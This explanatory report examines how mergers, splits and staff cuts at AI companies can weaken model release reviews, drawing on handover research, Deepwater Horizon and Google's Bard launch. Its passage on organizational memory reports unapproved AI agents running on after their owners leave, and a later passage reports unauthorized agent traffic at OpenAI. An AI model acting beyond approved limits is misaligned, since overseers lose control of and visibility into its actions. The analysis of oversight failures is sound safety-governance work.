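# Mergers and Reorganizations of AI Research Divisions as Safety Hazards

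## What does an AI research division do, and what has been reorganized since 2023?

An AI research division is the part of a company that designs and trains its AI models. Google has Google DeepMind, Meta has Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Amazon has a group called AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most mental work as well as a person. Research is the core of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The staff who test a new model for dangerous abilities usually work inside the research division or closely with it. Their findings inform the decision whether to release the model outside the company.

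Since 2023 these companies, along with Microsoft, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI, have reorganized, some of them several times. A reorganization here means a change in which units exist, who leads them or whom they report to, and includes mergers, splits and large staff cuts.

### The path of a model to release

Large models go through much the same stages at every company, though names and details differ. To build a model for a chat assistant and for writing software, researchers first train it to predict text, code and often images from an enormous collection of data. This stage, called pretraining, uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and an infrastructure team keeps them running. A post-training team then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The model works at this point, and employees may already be using it.

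An evaluation team next looks for abilities that could cause grave harm. Testers ask the model for help with growing or altering pathogens, have it try to break into simulated computer networks, and measure how much AI research it can do unaided. OpenAI's preparedness team did this work and also designed ways to contain the risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). At Google, a team of 90 specialists assesses the Gemini models for dangers that include chemical, biological and nuclear ones, Darth Sahara reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Evaluators need time and access, because those who get only an early version, or only a few days, may measure a weaker model than the one customers receive.

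How the company responds to the results depends on its safety framework, a published document that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger added safeguards or a halt. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model over cyber capabilities that, according to TNW, had reached the threshold OpenAI calls "critical".

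If the model comes near a threshold, a safeguards team builds protections to match. The team trains the model further to refuse harmful requests, sets up smaller models to screen requests and answers, limits who may open an account, and monitors for misuse. Security staff guard the weights, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove most of the other protections.

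Staff then take the evidence to a review body, an internal council or committee that examines a model or project before it proceeds. OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group for this purpose. The reviewers may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In addition to test results, a safety case must state a specific claim, for instance that the model with its safeguards gives a beginner no meaningful help towards a biological weapon. It must also set out each step from the results to the claim, so that a skeptical reader can find any weak step.

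One or a few senior executives usually decide whether to release a model. They hear from the reviewers and also from product managers, who have customers and launch dates to think about. They can choose a partial release, opening the model to a few testers first or switching some abilities off. The company releases the model with a model card, in which it reports the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Evaluation staff typically draft the card, and legal, policy and communications staff review it. The card is often the only sign outsiders have that the earlier steps took place.

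### Who can stop a model, and who answers for it

Two people with the same title can have very different power over this process because their decision rights differ. A decision right is the recognized authority of a named person or body to approve, delay or stop something. A head of safety has a decision right if a launch cannot go ahead without her signature and everyone involved knows it, but she has only influence if all she can do is write a memo against the launch.

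Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Whoever holds the decision right should also be accountable, but isn't always. For example, an executive may approve a model based on biological tests that nobody finished, and it may turn out later that no one in particular was responsible for making sure they were finished.

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers to whom it answers and who set its budget, staffing and promotions. These managers have a good deal of power even without a formal right to decide. For example, a manager who wants a launch this month can give the evaluators below him fewer people or less time without overruling them. When companies announce a reorganization, they nearly always describe the reporting lines but seldom tell the public who will hold the decision rights afterwards.

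### How the changes differ

A merger combines two units under a single leader. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain, its in-house AI research team, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Each unit in a merger has its own habits and may have its own review procedure, so someone has to choose between the procedures or write a new one.

A split breaks up one unit and gives its tasks to several others. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split its preparedness team this way at the end of July 2026, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, though according to TNW the division of the work by subject is not in dispute. The danger in a split is that none of the new owners may take on a task the old unit handled.

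A staff cut can remove the people who did the work without changing the organization chart. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs in October 2025. Resignations can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams all left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

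Changing only the reporting line alters who hires, promotes and pays the people who run the tests. It looks like the mildest type of reorganization because every employee may keep the same duties. Real reorganizations mix these types. A merger nearly always changes somebody's reporting line, and often brings a staff cut as well.

### The reasons companies give

Speed is the most common reason given for these reorganizations. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the merged unit needed to move faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how it made decisions. TNW reported at the time that the release of ChatGPT had led Google's management to issue a "code red", and that Brain and DeepMind had developed an internal rivalry. In his memo on Meta's cuts, Alexandr Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

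Computing power is a more technical reason to merge, and a strong one. A company that trains two large models side by side has to divide its chips between them, and each model comes out smaller or later than a joint one would. When Google gathered its model-building teams in Google DeepMind in April 2024, it also put the expensive computing for training under one arm of the company (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Mergers are also meant to end duplicate work and bring researchers closer to users. For the latter reason, the team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind in October 2024 (AI News, 2024). Google promised better feedback between the teams and faster deployment of new models in *The AI opportunity*.

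Some companies give safety as a reason for reorganizing. Google moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to where the models are built, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in July 2026 that faster training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, and he wanted it to have an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a tester in a distant department who first sees a model the week before launch can change very little about it.

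These are all statements of intent, made on the day of each change by the people who ordered it, and they may be incomplete. When Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, he said he did so because AGI was near. The Indian Express reported in *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* that the flagship version of Gemini had by then missed a planned June launch, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not explain what prompted the leadership changes.

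### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Microsoft has reorganized its AI work at least three times. In March 2024, it hired DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to lead a new division, Microsoft AI, according to Neowin. Chief executive Satya Nadella put Suleyman in charge of the teams for Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistant), the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, as well as a generative AI team. In January 2025, Microsoft formed a separate engineering group under Jay Parikh, formerly of Meta, to develop technology for Copilot and tools for customers to build their own AI services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft forms new AI engineering group led by Jay Parikh* (2025).

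Then, on March 17, 2026, the company took Copilot away from Suleyman's direct control. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman (2026) explained that the consumer and business versions would become one effort under Jacob Andreou, while Suleyman concentrates on building frontier models, the most capable kind. Suleyman and Andreou now report separately to Nadella, the chief executive. Andreou also has a "dotted line", or secondary reporting line, to Suleyman, and both men sit on a new five-person Copilot leadership team. Neither Nadella nor Suleyman mentioned a safety or review team, or said who decides whether a new model is fit to go into Copilot.

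Amazon reorganized its AGI team on December 17, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). The company combined the team, which is responsible for the Nova models and the software behind the Alexa voice assistant, with its chip designers and quantum computing researchers. Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and led much of its cloud business, took charge of the new organization, and Rohit Prasad, head of the AGI team, left at the end of the year. In a message to staff that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy described the advantages of optimizing models, chips and cloud software together. He did not mention safety staff either, and he left the rest of the organizational design for DeSantis to announce.

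Of the three, only Apple has named a safety group. On December 1, 2025, Apple (2025) announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI, would step down and that Amar Subramanya, who came from Microsoft, would lead its foundation models, machine learning research and a group for "AI Safety and Evaluation". Giannandrea had reported to chief executive Tim Cook, but Subramanya reports to Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, which puts Apple's head of AI one step further from the top (Fortune, 2025). The safety group is therefore also under Federighi, who, according to Apple's announcement, was responsible for delivering a more personalized Siri, Apple's voice assistant, the following year. Apple did not say where the safety group had been before, and did not include it in the announcement's list of what Giannandrea's organization was responsible for.

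### The reorganizations, 2023 to 2026

In the last column, "none mentioned" means only that the company announced no such move. A team can change hands without public notice.

| Date | Units affected | The company's stated reason | Did a safety or review team move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind merge into Google DeepMind | Hassabis: speed, pooled computing power, simpler decisions | Not into the new unit. Responsible AI work stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika |
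| March 2024 | Microsoft puts Copilot, Bing, Edge and a generative AI team in Microsoft AI | Nadella: bolder and faster work on consumer AI products | None mentioned |
| April 2024 | Google's model-building teams gather in Google DeepMind | Faster progress on capable AI | Yes: Responsible AI teams joined Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Google: better feedback, faster deployment | None mentioned |
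| January 2025 | Microsoft forms its CoreAI engineering group | A new generation of AI applications | Unclear |
| March 2025 | xAI acquires the social network X | Musk: combining data, models, computing power, distribution and staff | Unclear |
| June 2025 | Meta gathers its AI teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs | Pursuit of AI beyond human ability | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs there and spares TBD Lab, its group of star recruits | Wang: quicker decisions, more scope for each person | Unclear |
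| December 2025 | Apple's AI teams go to Subramanya, Khan and Cue | Apple: Giannandrea's retirement; closer alignment with similar teams | AI Safety and Evaluation came under Subramanya; earlier position not stated |
| December 2025 | Amazon joins its AGI, chip and quantum teams | Jassy: gains from optimizing across models, chips and cloud | None mentioned |
| February 2026 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquires xAI | Musk: computing in orbit | Unclear |
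| March 2026 | Microsoft unites Copilot under Andreou; Suleyman keeps the models | Nadella and Suleyman: one integrated product, full attention to models | None mentioned |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams go under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Chen: closer ties between safety and model development | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI divides the preparedness team's work by subject | Streamlining | Yes, but OpenAI denies having disbanded the team |
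| August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over Google DeepMind from Hassabis | Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*: faster work on models, time for Hassabis to think about AGI | None mentioned |
| September 2026 (planned) | Google's responsibility team of about 90 leaves Google DeepMind for global affairs | Part of a wider reorganization | Yes |

Google and OpenAI are both known to have moved safety staff, but they have not agreed on where those staff belong. Google placed its Responsible AI teams with its model builders in 2024. Two years later it arranged to move a responsibility team away from them and closer to the company's lobbyists, and employees feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did the opposite that summer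 and put safety under research. There is a case for either arrangement. A central team can become a place where warnings are merely filed, as TNW points out, but when the work is spread over several teams, none of them sees the whole picture.

An organization chart is therefore weak evidence of how well a company controls the release of its models. A company could move its safety staff anywhere in the organization and still have someone with the authority to stop a model, reviews that continue during the move, and a person accountable for the outcome. It could also accidentally lose any of these, and outsiders might not notice until a model is in use. Do such reorganizations make release decisions less safe, or do they only move the people who make those decisions?

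## How can a reorganization weaken a decision to release a model?

A reorganization changes who tests a model, who reads the results and who may block its release. Each of these changes can make the release decision worse. No one knows how often this happens at AI companies, so the evidence comes mostly from hospitals, where staff hand over responsibility for patients every day, and from the offshore oil industry.

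*Perspectives of Patient Handover among Paramedics and Emergency Department Members* describes a handover as the sharing of information, authority and accountability between people or teams. A reorganization is a handover of many duties at once, sometimes from people who have already left the company.

### Authority that passes to two people, or to nobody

Suppose two laboratories merge, and each has a head of safety who must approve a model before launch. The company announces who will lead the merged laboratory but not who will approve launches. If both heads keep approving them, a product manager in a hurry can take the model to the more lenient one. If both assume the new leader has taken over, a model can launch without anyone's approval.

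The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had two commanders when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the master, or captain, was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), authority did not pass to the master immediately when the explosions began. He did not know that he could order the rig disconnected from the well himself, and he asked the installation manager for permission. Paul Johnson, who had supervised the drilling from land for the rig's owner, Transocean, told an investigator four months later that he was not sure who had been in charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

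The confusion may not have changed the outcome. Another supervisor had already tried to disconnect the rig, but the signal never left the control panel. The double command was allowed through a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, and did not come from a reorganization. But the case illustrates how unclear authority may do no visible harm until someone has to decide within minutes.

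Inside an AI company, signs of this kind of failure would include messages from employees asking who has to sign off, two approvals for one model, or an approval from someone whose new post doesn't give them the authority to approve it. Outsiders might notice that a safety framework still names a post that no longer exists. Microsoft's division of work between Jacob Andreou and Mustafa Suleyman is worth watching because the announcement did not specify which of them can keep a model out of Copilot.

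### A review cut off midway

Testing a large model can take weeks. If a reorganization sends the testers to different departments halfway through, the finished results stay on file, but someone has to remember the tests that are still running. *Improving Compliance With Royal College of Surgeons Handover Standards* audited 12 days of surgical handovers and found 75 significant or pending investigations that staff had not documented, most involving scans still to come. A pending test is easy to forget because it has no result yet to alarm anyone. At an AI company, such a test might be a trial in which outside biologists are still grading the model's answers.

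The new team may instead start the review again. It inherits the tests and pass marks without the reasons for them, so it may keep a test that no longer suits the model or lower a pass mark after seeing the scores. Medical researchers guard against moving the pass mark by writing it down before a trial begins, and Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want the same discipline for AI reviews. They say a company builds up "review debt" when it trains or releases a new generation of models before properly assessing the open questions and incidents from the last one. A reorganization can add to this debt in a day if it leaves no one responsible for the open findings.

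A release decision interrupted by a reorganization is hardest to restart when nobody wrote down the procedure. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) describes AI companies' decisions about who gets what kind of access to a model as often ad hoc and opaque. It asks companies to publish a procedure and identify the groups accountable for the decisions. Without a written procedure, a new team has to work out from old emails what its predecessors would have done next.

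An interrupted review should leave evidence in the company's records. The model card may report tests of an earlier version than the one released, or it may omit, without explanation, a test that the previous card included. The company's internal files will contain a review with an opening date but no closing date.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Organizational memory is what an organization knows through its files, its routines and its staff. The files survive a reorganization best. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model scored badly on a virology test only because of a formatting fault. If she leaves without telling anyone, the low score stays on file and looks reassuring.

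Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, programs that wake on a schedule or trigger, read new information and act on it. An agent stores its instruction but not the purpose, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a procedure for taking agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough. The purpose of the filters and alarms around a model can also be lost, and a new team that doesn't know why a filter exists may remove it to make the product faster.

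Training and forms can prevent some of the loss. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality* evaluated 52 handover sessions covering 438 patients. Before staff received training and a checklist, they left 18% of patients out of handovers, mostly on night shifts. Afterwards they left out 6%, and the average handover took 1.58 minutes, up from 1.22. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* found that a structured form raised the share of data that doctors passed on from 73% to 93%.

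Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, and the study of forms counted only what doctors wrote down. Neither result shows whether the next doctor understood the case. According to *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process*, Behara and colleagues concluded that a handover is more than communication, because the person leaving and the person arriving work out a shared understanding together. Someone reading a document left by a colleague who has resigned can't do this, because the colleague is no longer there to question.

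One sign of lost knowledge is that a new team keeps calling former colleagues or repeats old tests to find out what the tests measured. Another is that staff follow an exception in the rules that nobody can explain.

### The problem of many hands

When several teams share a task, each can reasonably believe that another has done the checking. Suppose one team tests a model for biological dangers and another tests it for cyber dangers. The biologists assume the cyber team has tested whether the model can break into a laboratory's computers, while the cyber team considers that a biological question, so both teams finish their work without running the test.

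It is then hard to say who was at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes how so many government officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. His *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) adds that people in this position are also less likely to see that they bear some responsibility. Even before anything goes wrong, an evaluator who doesn't expect to be held responsible for a missed test has less reason to ask who is running it.

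Hospital staff also record the facts of a case more reliably than the name of the person in charge of it. *Improving Compliance With Royal College of Surgeons Handover Standards* reports that 113 of 118 handover records included the current diagnosis, but only 58 named the responsible consultant.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that the involvement of many people in a failure does not excuse them all. The defense "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse each of them in turn, leaving nobody responsible. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no single person is responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but one may well be responsible for skipping a usual precaution. Executives are not excused by failing to foresee a particular employee's mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, an executive who orders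 a reorganization without arranging for the handover of safety duties is partly responsible for any that nobody takes over.

His solution is to appoint people in advance to oversee the organization's structure, and to hold them accountable if they leave a known defect in place. He admits that this requires more people, though with more precisely defined duties. But putting overseers above other overseers duplicates work at each level and can bring the original problem back.

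An early sign of the problem is meeting minutes in which each team cites another team's check. A later sign is an accident report that does not say who did what. Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for writing "Information was not shared" without stating who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which positions needed changing.

### A manager whose success depends on shipping

A new reporting line can affect a review even if every evaluator keeps the same duties. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, was responsible for both promoting the industry and making it safe. Its senior officials also had improper ties to the companies, but Thompson argues that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without corruption. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split the agency into three to strengthen oversight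 by separating the conflicting tasks. A company that puts its evaluators under a head of product instead combines conflicting tasks under one manager.

Besides cutting the staff or time for testing, such a manager can promote the people who raise the fewest difficulties. Kembery and Reed note that wider access to a model can bring more paying customers, so he may well have an incentive to do this. After the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, critics of BP's merger with Amoco raised a related concern about cost targets.

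For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it being approved. They point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could endanger astronauts' lives. But overseers also need to know an organization well, which is harder when they are independent of it. Thompson observes that much of this knowledge comes from experience inside the organization and from friendly colleagues. Evaluators who sit with the researchers may learn of a problem months earlier than those in a separate department, but they may also find it harder to object.

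To detect this route, one would compare three figures from before and after the new manager arrived: the number of evaluators, the days allowed for testing and the number of decisions that changed after an objection. The number of launches stopped is less useful because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, frequent stops may mean either that the supervisors are alert or that the work reaching them is poor.

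### Attention taken up by the change itself

Staff in a reorganization spend time on interviews for their own jobs, new software and meetings about who does what. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the rig's master was showing BP and Transocean executives around. A senior member of the drilling crew acknowledged that without the tour he would have been on the drill floor during key tests. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the visit kept key staff from dealing with the well, and that it may also explain why the crew did not sound the general alarm after two gas detectors went off. A reorganization is a much larger disturbance than a visit and can occupy managers for months.

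Handovers are easily interrupted. In *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover*, researchers watched 97 handovers, which lasted less than two and a half minutes on average. Interruptions, commonly caused by telephone calls, occurred in 34% of them.

Distraction would show in postponed tests and slower responses to alerts. It should fade once people have settled into their new jobs, unless another reorganization follows and change fatigue sets in. A useful measure is the time between a warning sign and someone understanding it. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. That delay began well before OpenAI's reorganizations at the end of July, so they can't have caused it, and delays this long also occur without a reorganization.

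### A calculation with 40 duties

Small failure rates add up when there are many duties to hand over. Suppose a reorganization affects 40 safety duties, such as watching for a certain kind of misuse or keeping the list of people with access to the weights, and each transfer succeeds with a probability of 0.98. The chance that none is lost is 0.98^40, or about 45%. After a second, similar reorganization, the chance that none has been lost in either is 0.98^80, or about 20%. To have a 95% chance of losing none in a single reorganization, a company would need to keep the failure rate to about one transfer in 780.

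These numbers are invented. The trauma staff left out 18% of patients before training and 6% after it. Both rates are much worse than 2%, but the staff had a minute or two for each patient, while a company can prepare for months.

The calculation also assumes that the transfers are independent, which is unlikely. If four people hold ten duties each, and each person hands over either everything or nothing, the chance of losing no duty rises to 0.98^4, or about 92%. The average loss is still 0.8 duties per reorganization, but any loss now involves at least ten duties.

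Staff can also recover lost duties. If they notice and restore three out of every four, the chance that none stays lost after one reorganization is about 82%. This helps only if they restore the duties before the next launch, and some duties matter much more than others. A company can manage for a while without an up-to-date contact list, but not without anyone watching for theft of the weights.

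### "Who Can Say No?" and its decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues published *Who Can Say No?* in October 2026, a month after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace of development. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while this can still change the outcome. They want every company that builds or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

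1. Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that has been used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested such a procedure may say so instead.

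The decision register would apply the first question to each important decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Afterwards, it would add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary naming the person who decided. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential to protect junior staff. Each AI agent would have its own entry with an owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

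Such a register would help most with unclear authority and the problem of many hands. After a merger, anyone could look up who held a decision right and check whether that person still works there. Expiry dates would be useful for people as well as agents, because if a decision right lapsed when its holder changed jobs, the company would have to name a successor. The register would help less with lost knowledge, since a short entry cannot hold everything an evaluator knows about a doubtful score. Maintaining it would also take time from people already busy with the reorganization.

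Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for their proposal by analogy. They list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but call them illustrations, not evidence that the arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. They recognize that a company could log objections after the decision was made, and that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Even so, the first step they ask for would take little effort, since a company could publish the names of those who can stop a launch without revealing anything about its models.

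### How a merger can improve the decision

A merger can repair the same faults that it can cause. Before 2010, several agencies oversaw offshore drilling but none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster. Putting divided units under one head can close such gaps. In the example of the biological and cyber teams, a joint manager would see both lists of tests and could notice a missing test. A merger also gives managers a chance to name a single owner for each decision, much as the U.S. Coast Guard recommended a clearly designated person in charge on every rig, in normal operation and in emergencies.

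New people can also be an advantage. *Perspectives of Patient Handover among Paramedics and Emergency Department Members* lists catching mistakes as one of the benefits of a handover. A reviewer who has to ask why a test exists may discover that it never measured what the old team thought it did.

A merger that replaces two reviewers with one can weaken a release decision if either reviewer could previously stop a launch. Suppose each had an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw, and their judgments were independent. The chance that at least one would catch it was 96%, and it falls to 80% when only one remains. Ending duplicated authority clearly helps, however, where either person could approve a launch alone, because nobody can then seek approval from one after the other refuses.

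## Who decided on model releases at Google after Brain and DeepMind merged?

In March 2023, a group of senior Google leaders approved the launch of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, although two of the company's reviewers had reportedly advised against it. Google merged Brain and DeepMind a month later. Over the next two years, it described several councils that reviewed its models, but it is unclear from these descriptions who made the final release decision and how much power any council had to refuse a release.

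### Two systems of review before the merger

DeepMind used AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a careful release. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote that the laboratory had to examine the ethical implications of its research rigorously. An internal committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations, according to DeepMind's *Reflections and lessons on sharing one of our greatest accomplishments* (2023). The Next Web (2023) reported that its members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. They discussed, among other things, which projects needed outside advice. Neither description of the committee includes a right to block projects.

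The laboratory had also failed to win more independence from Google. Its founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In spring 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson said the laboratory still had "operational autonomy", but the board gave Google's executives a say over its work two years before the merger.

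Google had its own system for everything else, based on its AI Principles, a 2018 list of objectives and prohibitions that included a ban on weapons. A central team reviewed the ethics of new AI technologies before launch. In a statement to the U.S. Senate, Google's Tulsee Doshi called the process "scalable and repeatable".

Two Google employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg report. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. If the two employees are right, a team building a chatbot for the public could often choose whether to have an ethics review.

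The Advanced Technology Review Council was above these reviews. Its members included Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, and Kent Walker, the president of global affairs and chief legal officer, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Khaleej Times. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared to review products that Google expected to show at its May conference. Dean therefore helped review new technology while managing many of the people who built it.

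### Faster reviews and the launch of Bard

Google began speeding up its reviews soon after ChatGPT came out. The Khaleej Times reported that a slide presentation described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked technology for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Google also planned to let development teams conduct some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. It wanted to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Factual accuracy and safety were priorities for a search engine with a chatbot, but for other products the company would only try to limit hateful or toxic content, not prevent it.

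Victor, in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, describes managers asking staff for "Bard speed". Legal review of a new feature could take just a day, and some features that would once have taken three months to prepare took a week.

Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, told its members that a score of 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough for a launch, according to Insurance Journal. Her stated reason for accepting a lower score was the need to release products faster, rather than a flaw in the old pass mark. Products still had to score 100 percent in some categories, such as child safety.

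Some employees who tried Bard before its launch were alarmed. One wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal request that the company not launch it. In a risk evaluation the following month, two reviewers who worked for Gennai recommended blocking the release, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), which summarizes a New York Times account.

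People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis on to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Gennai also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed.

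The two versions conflict on whether the leaders were told honestly what the reviewers advised. Gennai's critics are unnamed, and she had an obvious interest in defending herself. But she confirmed that she had changed the document, and in both versions the reviewers could describe the dangers but had no right to decide on the release. If Gennai did delete their recommendation, the leaders had that right but lacked some of the evidence they needed to decide well.

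The leaders who approved Bard have not visibly been held accountable. Gennai described them as a group and said that the decision wasn't solely hers. The group may have been the Advanced Technology Review Council or a separate committee. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Even if the release was defensible, outsiders can't tell who approved it.

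### What the four leaders received in April 2023

Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023, one day after Bloomberg published its report on the weakened ethics reviews. The announcements set out the new jobs of four people in some detail:

- Demis Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put him in charge of developing the company's "most capable and responsible general AI systems", which would also power its next products.
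- Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. He would help set the direction of AI research and lead the most important technical projects, the first of them a series of models that handle images and other media as well as text.
- Koray Kavukcuoglu, a research leader at DeepMind, was to lead a new Scientific Board that would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership team under him.
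- James Manyika took over Google Research, including its work on privacy, security and responsible AI, in addition to the technology and society teams he already ran.

Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated", but *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned his seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council. If he kept it, he was reviewing releases with much less of a stake in any one team's launch; otherwise, someone else gained a share in important release decisions without a public announcement.

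Both leaders promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but neither said how the merged unit would review its models. Hassabis put Eli Collins, a vice president of product, on his leadership team, but did not name a head of safety or mention DeepMind's review committee. The Scientific Board could have taken on safety reviews, but its stated task was to advance research. Hassabis told employees he expected many questions about what the new unit would mean for their teams, and that its leaders would answer as quickly as they could.

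A first-day announcement can't cover everything, and Google may have settled the matter in internal documents. The safest conclusion is that employees could not have worked out from these two messages alone who had to approve their next model.

### The councils that Google described afterwards

Google DeepMind's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a fuller description that October, after the British government asked AI companies about their safety practices ahead of an international summit. The process it describes begins when researchers propose to build or update a model. A Responsible Development and Innovation team first checks whether the model may pose ethical or safety risks. If it may, the team and the model's developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which they revise at several stages of development. Evaluators also test the most important models.

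The assessment and test results then go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of Google DeepMind's senior leaders. The council "makes recommendations" on whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on any conditions it should meet. The company did not say who receives these recommendations. It could be Hassabis or the executives in charge of a product, and they may be free to reject the council's advice.

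The council looks like the successor to DeepMind's old committee. Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 that the council had met regularly for more than five years, so it must have existed long before the merger, perhaps under a different name. DeepMind's review procedure therefore probably survived, with council members drawn from across the merged unit. This may have been an improvement for the former Brain researchers, whose products had previously gone through Google's mostly voluntary reviews and who now belonged to a laboratory with a council that met regularly. Google did not publish a comparison of the two procedures, so this is an inference.

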